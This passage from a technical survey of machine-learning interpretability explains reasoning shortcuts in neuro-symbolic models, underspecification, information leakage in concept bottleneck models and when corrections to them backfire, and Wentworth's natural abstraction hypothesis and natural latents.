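The argument requires that the second half of the network can be changed to undo T. A builder can prevent this by writing the second half by hand. This design is common in *neuro-symbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with logical or arithmetic rules. A network reads concepts from the input, and a fixed rule works out the answer from them. The rule gives the concepts names, but the network may still not learn what those names mean.

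It may not. Suppose that a network sees pairs of handwritten digits. It reads each picture separately as a number from 0 to 9, and a fixed rule adds the two numbers. Training provides only the correct sums, and the pictures come in just four combinations:

- 2 + 5 = 7
- 3 + 4 = 7
- 2 + 4 = 6
- 3 + 5 = 8

Let t be the number that the network reads when it sees a 2. To get the first sum right, it must read a 5 as 7 − t. The third sum means it must read a 4 as 6 − t, and then the second means it must read a 3 as t + 1. The fourth sum adds nothing new, because (t + 1) + (7 − t) is always 8. So every t from 0 to 6 works:

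| t | Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Reads 5 as | Answer for 2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| **2** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **5** |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

Six of the seven readings are wrong, but all seven give perfect scores in training and on any test set made of the same four combinations. A million more pictures of these sums wouldn't change that. The errors show only when the network is tested on a new combination, such as 2 + 3, which comes out as 1 if t = 0. A single example of 2 + 2 = 4 would rule out the six wrong readings, because it requires 2t = 4.

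*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on mistakes like this, which researchers call *reasoning shortcuts*. A model takes a reasoning shortcut when it assigns the wrong concepts but still gets the right final answers under the known rules.

One of their examples is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reads every pedestrian as a red light will always stop when it should, even if the training pictures include every combination of pedestrians and lights. But it will wrongly report a red light as the reason for stopping when somebody is crossing the road. If an engineer then puts the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

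### When shortcuts arise

A shortcut is possible when the rule gives the same answer for different concepts and the network is flexible enough to substitute one for another. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a flexible network can replace each of them with any of the M, so there are M^M ways to get that answer right. In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop" (a pedestrian, a red light, or both) and one means "go". That gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 assignments that always produce the right action, of which 26 are shortcuts.

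The count grows quickly. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so for that sum alone, a network that reads both pictures jointly has 10¹⁰ ways to assign digits to the pictures and still get the sum right.

Several papers from 2025 work out what follows from this, and Marconato and colleagues summarise their results:

- **He and Li** treat the training examples as equations that the concepts must satisfy, as in the table of digits. They prove that a task is learnable if and only if the equations have exactly one solution. If there are several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree.
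- **Bortolotti and colleagues** deal with networks that give probabilities, which could hedge between several shortcuts. They prove that if the count of definite shortcuts is zero, then any model that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the right concepts. This assumes that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. It also requires that hedging between concepts with different answers never makes the model more certain of an answer, which is true of the common probabilistic designs.
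- **Van Krieken and colleagues** show that many of these networks can't even express doubt about a shortcut. Suppose the rule is whether two binary digits differ, and the network can't tell whether a picture shows "1, 0" or "0, 1". It should give each a probability of one half. But if it assigns a separate probability to each digit, as many do, it also gives a probability of one quarter to "1, 1", which leads to the wrong answer.

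The 2 + 2 example illustrates an older result by Wang and colleagues (2023). They considered networks that process each part of the input separately and in the same way. If the rule gives a different answer for each pair of identical concepts, then as the error on answers approaches zero, so does the error on concepts. Addition has this property, since 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 all have different answers. But pairs of identical digits must also appear in the data, and the four sums above contain none.

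The guarantee weakens as the number of concepts per example grows. With k concepts, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error. With two digits (k = 2), reducing the answer error a hundredfold reduces the bound on the concept error only tenfold.

### What removes shortcuts

The four sums can be used to compare remedies. Each row of this table adds one thing to the original training data or task:

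| Addition | Values of t that still fit | Wrong readings left |
|---|---|---|
| More pictures of the same four sums | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| The network must redraw each digit from its reading | All except 3 | 5 |
| Labels for which of the two digits is larger | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Labels for the product as well as the sum | 2 | 0 |
| The example 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Labels on the pictures of one digit | 2 | 0 |

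Redrawing the digits excludes only t = 3, where the network maps 2 and 4 to the same number, which doesn't determine which digit to draw. It doesn't exclude a network that keeps the digits distinct but swaps their labels. How much a second task helps depends on the task. Marconato and colleagues find this in a similar example, where adding a task with products removes every shortcut but adding one with comparisons does not.

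The design of the network can also reduce the number of shortcuts. If the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads both digits jointly has 15 possible shortcuts. One that reads them separately has only one, reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Reading objects separately is easy when each has its own picture, but harder when they appear in the same one, such as a pedestrian and a traffic light in a street scene.

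The remedies have worked less well outside toy examples. Labelling the concepts removed all shortcuts from digit sums and from two sets of puzzles about simple shapes. So did giving the network only a few labelled examples of each concept to compare new inputs with. None of the remedies in the review has removed all shortcuts from driving images, where researchers tried these two methods and two others.

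If other remedies fail, a developer can still check for undetermined concepts by training several networks and comparing their concept predictions. If accurate networks disagree, the training task hasn't determined the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. A single network's confidence is a poor guide because these models tend to assign high confidence to wrong concepts.

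Builders often don't know the rule either, so they let the model learn it along with the concepts. This restores some of the freedom to change both halves of the network at once. Suppose the task is to output 1 if two digits have an odd sum and 0 otherwise, and the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. A model can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. It gets every training pair right but outputs −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Bortolotti and colleagues found that many remedies for ordinary shortcuts don't work when the rule is learned too. Even labels on the concepts may not be enough, because a model can read the concepts correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

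Nobody has a good estimate of how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Marconato and colleagues cite many cases where networks learned shortcuts under standard training, but most of these cases come from benchmarks.

### Many models with the same score

This kind of ambiguity also arises in ordinary linear regression, which has neither hidden units nor hand-written rules. The statistician Leo Breiman used that example in 2001 when he named the ambiguity the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and many of the resulting models may fit almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which inputs matter. Rudin's hope of finding simple models as accurate as black boxes depends on this effect. The effect also underlies the trouble that Chang and colleagues had with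 additive models whose curves showed conflicting patterns for race.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what happens to such models when conditions change. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same score on held-out data. Because the scores are so close, small choices such as the random seed determine which model a developer gets.

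Underspecification differs from the asthma case, where the hospital records made the asthma rule predictive, so accurate models tended to learn it. With underspecification, a model that would work well elsewhere may be just as accurate on the test set as one that wouldn't, and the developer may get either.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. A standard model has two numbers that people can interpret, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. With time in days, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the standard equations imply that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the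 second. In both versions, the names "transmission rate" and "infectious period" refer to the right quantities, but at least one version has the wrong values for them.

D'Amour and colleagues also used real genetic data to build 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Many genetic variants occur together so often that a model can use one in place of another, and each model used a different selection of variants. All the models did about equally well on held-out people from the same mainly British group as the training data. Their performance varied much more on people outside that group, and a model's rank in the first group was only weakly related to its rank in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

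In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a neural network to classify images, changing only the random seed. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, 75.9% with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points, but that accuracy didn't determine how well each copy would classify images from changed conditions.

These experiments measured only predictions, so two networks that predicted differently might still have the same hidden units and weigh them differently. Tests under changed conditions also can't detect every difference. They may expose a network that treats pedestrians as red lights, but the network with units s and b and the one with units u and v would agree on every picture of a ball under any conditions, so telling them apart requires examining their hidden units.

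### What the argument leaves open

Accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns human concepts, though it may still be likely to learn them. Six of the seven readings of the digits are wrong, but a network doesn't necessarily have a six in seven chance of learning a wrong one, because training doesn't make every solution equally likely.

The optimiser influences which solution a model learns. When a linear model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings can fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, converges to the one with the smallest weights if it starts from zero. The architecture also influences the solution, as the drop from 15 shortcuts to one shows. The data matter too, since one extra sum can rule out every wrong reading.

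Reizinger and colleagues measured such a preference in a small language model. They trained it on strings like "aabb", in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. Then they gave it beginnings that break this order, such as "abaa". These never occur in the training data, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model continues them. The model still made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds, compared with none before training. Training alone had therefore given it some tendency to balance the letters. The researchers then trained two more models with extra examples that encouraged or discouraged balancing. All three models reached the same test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

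Locatello and colleagues accept that preferences like these may be enough to separate the factors in practice, but the preferences have to suit the data. Their 12,000 models all had the same architecture and optimiser, yet whether they separated size from shape still depended heavily on the random seed.

Large models trained on huge collections of captioned images may have an advantage, because captions mention colour, shape and thousands of other things people have words for. Marconato and colleagues think it quite likely that such models have to distinguish some elementary concepts to match so many images with their captions. But they add that such models have misidentified basic visual concepts in recent tests.

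## Training models on labelled concepts, and what leaks through

In the arithmetic example, labelling the pictures of a single digit removed every wrong reading. Builders can also label concepts such as "bone spur" or "black wing" if they can find people to do it. They train a network to predict the labelled concepts first, then to work out its answer using only those predictions. This extends readable models to X-rays and photographs. But a network can get every labelled concept right and still pass on information that the concepts' names don't cover.

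### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the standard design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first part of a concept bottleneck model turns an input into k scores, one for each labelled concept, and the second part computes an answer from those scores alone. To convert an ordinary network, a builder resizes one hidden layer to k units and trains each unit to match one concept. People label the concepts only for the training data, and the trained model predicts them for new inputs.

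Training uses two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the answer is from the right one. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining them:

- **Independent training.** The first part learns to predict concepts from inputs, and the second learns to predict answers from the *true* concepts. The two parts meet only when the model is used.
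- **Sequential training.** The first part learns the concepts, and then the second learns to predict answers from the first part's scores.
- **Joint training.** Both parts learn at once, by reducing L_Y + λL_C. The number λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network.

### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. Knee error in this table is the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 3.

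| Model | Knee error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, where a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard network trained on all of it. A jointly trained model came within 2.4 percentage points of the standard network on the bird task.

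The main attraction is that a person can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can change that score and let the second part recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values, which assumes that the expert is always right. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models gained most from corrections, because their second part had learned from true values.

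Labelled concepts can also help when conditions change. In another test, the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so "black wing" appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the joint model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

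They also checked whether the standard network had learned the same concepts without being taught them, using a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a concept from another model's representation. On birds, the probe got 9% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On knees, its error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53. The probe could only take weighted sums of units, so the standard network may have represented the concepts in a more complicated form. Even so, when the important concepts are already known, teaching them seems to work better than leaving the network to learn them on its own.

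Correcting a model's score for a concept shows only how the model's answer depends on that score, not whether the concept causes the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well even though causing swelling in a knee would not cause arthritis.

### A correct concept that gives away the answer

Suppose diseases A and B are equally common and both always cause spots. A model gives the concept "spots" a score of 0.7 for patients with A and 0.9 for patients with B. If scores above 0.5 count as "present", the model is right about spots every time. But the second part of the model, which predicts the disease from these scores, can separate A from B perfectly with a cutoff of 0.8, even though the true concept can't distinguish them because every patient has spots.

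A doctor who reads "spots: present, diagnosis: B" will think the spots explain the diagnosis, although they fit A equally well. Correcting the concept makes things worse. If the model misses the spots on a patient with A and scores them 0.3, the doctor will correct the score to 1. That is above 0.8, so the model diagnoses B, as it will for every patient whose score is set to 1. In their bird models, Koh and colleagues often set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores instead. Here that would be 0.9, which also leads to B.

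*Leakage* occurs when a concept's score carries information that the concept's true value does not contain. In a reasoning shortcut, by contrast, the model gets the concept itself wrong.

Researchers define leakage using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U; V) = H(V) − H(V | U)

H(V) is the uncertainty about V, in bits, and H(V | U) is what remains once U is known. For two equally likely diseases, H(Y) = 1 bit. Knowing that a patient has spots removes none of it, so I(C; Y) = 0. Knowing the score removes all of it, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 1, where Ĉ is the model's score for the true concept C. There are two kinds of leakage:

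- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score for concept i tells more about the answer than the true concept does.
- **Leakage between concepts:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score for concept i tells more about concept j than the true concept i does. For example, the score for spots might run higher in patients who also have a fever, even if spots and fever are unrelated.

Joint training can reward task leakage. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a score of p for a concept that is present gives a loss of −ln p. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 give an average loss of 0.23. Scoring everyone 1 would reduce this loss to zero, but the second part would then separate A from B no better than chance, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the second part can use the leak to separate the diseases with almost no loss, the leaky model has the lower total loss whenever λ is below 3.

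A larger λ doesn't necessarily stop the leak, because the model can use smaller differences between concept scores. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 add only 0.015 to the concept loss on average, and a sharp enough cutoff between them still separates the diseases. The total loss is lower with this leak than without it until λ reaches about 46.

### Early evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained knee models with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared each with a model that received that concept's true value. The models given the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so a unit labelled with one clinical finding was carrying a lot of other information about the knee. Independent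 and sequential models generally had errors much closer to those of the models given the true value.

The researchers also made heat maps of the pixels that most affected the prediction of each concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers doubt that these methods suit the purpose, so the maps are weak evidence. The labels may also partly explain the results. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, so any part of the bird that reveals its species also helps to predict its wing pattern label.

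Leakage can also happen without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no", which is no help in telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, trained to do this from the first network's scores, got 69% of the digits right, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network had never seen an odd-or-even label, but its scores depended on how much each picture looked like a 4 or a 5, which gave some information about which digit it was.

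In a second experiment, each case had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were. A model that used only the true values of two concepts could not have an AUC above 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with just those two labelled concepts reached 0.999, and each of its units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

Labelling all three concepts reduced the leakage but didn't remove it. Each unit still predicted concepts it wasn't meant to encode, with an AUC above 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no leakage. Labelling two concepts and adding a free unit for the third didn't help much either. The free unit didn't consistently pick up the third concept, and sometimes contained information about the labelled ones.

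### Measuring leakage

A model's concept accuracy doesn't show how much it leaks, as the spots example makes clear. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose a score for each kind of leakage. Their score for task leakage in concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the spots example gets a 1. A second score compares how much information the model's concepts carry about each other with how much the true concepts carry.

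In their experiments, two models correctly predicted all the concepts and answers for pictures of simple 3D shapes. The researchers then replaced every concept score with its true value, which should make no difference to a model that uses the concepts as intended. One model still got every answer right, but the other, trained with a λ ten times smaller, dropped to about 33% accuracy. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task-leakage score and the accuracy lost after this replacement ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

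Parisini and colleagues also found that leakage increases when λ is small. It also increases when a score can take more values than the concept needs, because the extra values can hold other information. In seven of the nine kinds of model they tested, leakage rose when the second part was too simple for the task. If the answer depends on two concepts in combination and the second part can only add up scores, the first part may do some of the combining and store the result in a concept's score.

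The most consistent cause of leakage was an *incomplete concept set*, a list that omits something needed to predict the answer. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model. A builder can test for this beforehand by training several classifiers on the true concept labels alone. If none predicts the answer well, the list is probably incomplete.

### What it costs to stop the leak

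The training described so far requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the score from encoding other information about the input. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) conclude in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the word "bottleneck" is misleading, since in the worst case a score could encode the entire input.

A third proposed loss penalises differences between inputs with the same concept value. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. In the spots example, it would pull the scores for both patients with A and patients with B towards 3. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small differences between them hard to use.

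To test it, they left some factors unlabelled and measured how much of the uncertainty about them the scores removed, beyond what the labelled concepts already explained. The table shows results for predicting an object's shape in simple images (the MPI3D dataset) and a bird's species.

| Model | Hidden information, shapes | Accuracy, shapes | Hidden information, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
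| Standard network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the shapes, most of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy came from leakage. When the researchers stopped the leakage, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, although the models still predicted every labelled concept correctly. Two other designs that restrict what reaches the second part scored 24.2%, so the labelled concepts seem to contain little information about shape.

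The bird results are less dramatic. The ordinary bottleneck contained as much hidden information as the standard network, and the strongest penalty removed about a third of it but lowered accuracy by four points. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, the strongest penalty only reduced the hidden information from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues accept that removing all of it is difficult when images vary a lot.

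A small leak may be enough for full accuracy. On a second set of simple shapes, the weak penalty reduced the hidden information from 18.1% to 2.5%, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With the medium penalty, the hidden information fell to 0.2% and accuracy to 32.2%.

### Concepts labelled by other models

Concept labels are expensive, so many builders now get them from vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can estimate how well a phrase like "a bird with a hooked beak" fits a picture. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three such designs on three datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* The machine labels could differ considerably from the experts' labels, even when experts had written the descriptions. Many models also gave correct answers from poor concepts, and task accuracy was not strongly related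 to concept quality.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues start with the concepts whose true values are least related to the answer. They train one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the model's scores, then repeat this as they add more concepts. If the scores predict the answer better than the true values do, the model is leaking. They give the example of a model that classifies celebrities as male or female. Its score for the concept "young" might also encode the name of a basketball team visible in the photograph, because the name helps to predict "male".

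Using a vision-language model to label concepts saves the cost of labelling them by hand, but its training doesn't guarantee that it uses "hooked beak" as a birdwatcher would. Parisini and colleagues add that the model's representation of a picture may contain information about the answer, which then leaks into the concept scores.

### Can leakage be harmless?

Most researchers who study leakage want to remove it. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. If the model finds a clue that it has, it may store that clue in the score for aggressiveness. The concepts then no longer show a doctor how the model reached its recommendation, and changing the score may also change what the model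 infers about the spread. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task isn't suitable for this kind of model if no more concept labels are available.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labelling many concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. A model that uses only the labelled concepts will be less accurate, and people who need accurate predictions won't use it. Accurate predictions require the missing information, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues that builders should control where in the model it goes.

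Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions, one of which is that each concept's representation splits into a part that a correction changes and a part that it doesn't.

1. **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything in the input X that helps to predict the answer and that the true concepts leave out.
2. **Localisation:** the part that a correction changes contains what its concept adds to the prediction, so this information isn't scattered elsewhere.

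He encourages this by adding a loss that scores the model's answers when all its concepts are set to their true values. The second part then has to use the true concepts properly, and the remainders have to supply whatever is missing.

His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had no extra capacity and learned its second part from true concepts, so it leaked very little, and it identified 47.6% of the birds. The other had 500 additional unlabelled units and used the new loss, and it identified 73.3%. The two predicted the labelled concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937, and the larger model also gained more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units that each model's second part weighted most heavily. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two low-leakage models that differed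 only in their random seeds shared 4.45, and without the new loss the overlap was only 2.01.

This shows that a model with an incomplete concept set can be accurate, predict its labelled concepts well and respond to corrections, but not that those concepts explain its answers. The larger model identified 26% more of the birds correctly, and it needed information from outside the 22 concepts to do so. The comparison of weights covers only the top five units, and 500 others could have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but points out that a model without leakage can't explain what its concepts omit either.

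Part of the disagreement is about what counts as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga includes information in the extra units, even though it is separate from the named concepts' scores and may not contaminate them. This is less misleading than the spots example, where the extra information is inside a score labelled "spots", because a user can at least see that some units have no name. But Koh and colleagues had already warned that unnamed units may also contain information about a named concept, which makes it impossible to correct that concept cleanly.

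Poor results after corrections show that a model leaks, but good results don't rule out leakage. *Concept embedding models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga helped to develop, give each concept two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the list for a concept's true value contained more information about the answer than the other list did. Correcting a concept could therefore improve the answer by selecting the more informative list, whatever the concept meant. They also cite earlier results in which these models identified birds about as well after researchers removed up to 90% of the labelled concepts.

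### When a correction makes things worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's loss scores the model when every concept is correct. Doctors will rarely check every concept, so what happens after a few corrections matters more. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a correction can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding.

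A version of the cancer example shows why. Suppose that a model has one named concept, whether the tumour looks aggressive, and one unnamed unit. Each combination of aggressiveness and spread requires a different treatment. The unnamed unit is 1 if the model's prediction of aggressiveness matches whether the cancer has spread (both yes or both no) and 0 otherwise. The second part of the model can use these two numbers to calculate whether the cancer has spread.

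Suppose a patient's tumour is aggressive and has spread, but the model misreads it as not aggressive. The unnamed unit is 0, because "not aggressive" and "spread" don't match, and the second part correctly infers that the cancer has spread. A doctor then corrects the concept to "aggressive". The unnamed unit stays at 0, so the second part now infers that the cancer has *not* spread. This new mistake may be far more serious than the one the doctor corrected.

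If aggressiveness and spread are independent and each is present in half of patients, this model meets the localisation condition exactly. The less often it misreads the tumour, the closer it comes to sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss would discourage this arrangement because it penalises errors made after all the concepts have been corrected. But when there are many concepts, the loss does not cover any state in which only some are correct.

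Verghese and colleagues measured how often this matters in bird models that each had 50 concepts and some unnamed units. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, and called an order harmful if the average loss ever rose above its starting level. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss alone, correcting every concept reduced the average loss slightly, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss reduced this to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

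The harm was usually small. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss alone, the largest increase during correction averaged 0.0054, compared with an increase of 0.0198 after full correction in models trained without it. The added penalty reduced the average from 0.0054 to 0.0004. These are averages over many birds, so a correction that does almost no harm overall could still do serious harm in a single case. A doctor correcting one patient's record could not tell from these results whether that patient is an exception.

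The experiments therefore support Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but his two conditions don't guarantee it. Builders have to train models for partial corrections and test those corrections directly. More incomplete sets of labelled concepts were also associated with more harm from corrections, so correcting a model is least safe when it most needs the extra information.

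### Passing names between a model and a person

Marconato and colleagues (2023) treat interpretability as a model's ability to communicate with a particular person, and compare it to a game of passing names. The person has names for concepts, such as "size" and "colour", but the model's units have no names, so the person has to work out which name belongs to which unit. A name has passed successfully if the person can rely on it to understand the unit in new cases. They call the property that makes this possible *alignment*.

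Alignment requires disentanglement, which Marconato and colleagues define through interventions. If a unit's value changes when one factor in the world is held fixed and the others are changed, the unit encodes more than that factor. The "spots" unit encodes more than spots, because its score moves from 0.7 to 0.9 when the spots stay the same but the disease changes from A to B. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage can be understood in general as a lack of disentanglement, and therefore of alignment.

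Disentanglement alone isn't enough. A unit might respond only to a ball's size but be high for small and large balls and low for medium ones. A person who called it "size" would expect a higher value to mean a larger ball. Matching units to a person's concepts is also harder when those concepts influence each other, because changing one factor in the world may then change others. Marconato and colleagues also cover this case and concepts that form separate blocks.

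On this account, concept labels help only if they match what the user means by the name. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues settled inconsistent labels by majority vote. If most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even a white one. A model could predict these labels perfectly, with no leakage, and its "black wings" unit would still mean something like "belongs to a species that usually has black wings", while most birdwatchers would take the name to describe the bird in the picture.

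## The case that good prediction recovers human concepts

Some researchers think builders may not need concept labels. They argue that human concepts are good summaries of the world, so a system that learns to predict the world well should end up with much the same ones.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A sled contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few numbers are enough to predict its speed. Most details of a system affect only what is nearby, and a short summary can hold the information that matters further away. Wentworth applies the idea to everyday words such as "trees", "pencils" and "apples" as well as to science.

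In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he splits it into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- **Human-compatibility.** People use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many different kinds of mind and machine learn approximately the same summaries.

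He treats the first two as empirical claims and the third as a mathematical one. If all three are true, a model that predicts well will probably learn many human concepts without anyone labelling them.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a few examples. So few examples can't rule out every other possible meaning, so babies must do most of the grouping before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people converge on the same concepts, but people also have similar brains and senses, which machines don't share.

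The claim that the summaries are short has less mathematical support than it may seem. One of Wentworth's results, the Telephone theorem, is about information passing along a chain in which each link depends only on the one before. Information about the first link can be lost but not recovered, so whatever survives far along the chain is passed on almost intact. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* objects that the theorem doesn't limit how much survives. For example, a chain that copies every message perfectly satisfies the theorem but has no short summary.

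Convergence may also depend on how a system learns. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* noted that neural networks have different inductive biases from people, which is one explanation for adversarial examples. The reader suggested that a proof of convergence might need assumptions about the loss or the learning algorithm.

### When two good predictors must share a concept

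Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of convergence for ideal reasoners. Two such reasoners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and that Alice's latent Λ is the temperature. It has two properties, at least approximately:

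- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows the temperature, one chunk gives her no more information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either chunk alone reveals the temperature: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. If Bob's latent also mediates between the chunks, Alice has her guarantee if and only if hers is natural. The proof is short:

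1. Everything the two chunks have in common passes through Bob's latent, because it mediates. The chunks have the temperature in common, because each reveals it. Bob's latent must therefore determine the temperature.
2. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of whichever he picks, each chunk alone must determine it, which is redundancy.

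The theorem still works when the properties hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

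The theory of natural latents gives some support to the view that good prediction recovers human concepts. If a network correctly predicts the probabilities of X₂ from X₁, its hidden layer must contain everything in X₁ that bears on X₂. The layer therefore mediates between X₁ and X₂, and any natural latent must be a function of its hidden units. A natural latent is also the smallest possible mediator, so Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents.

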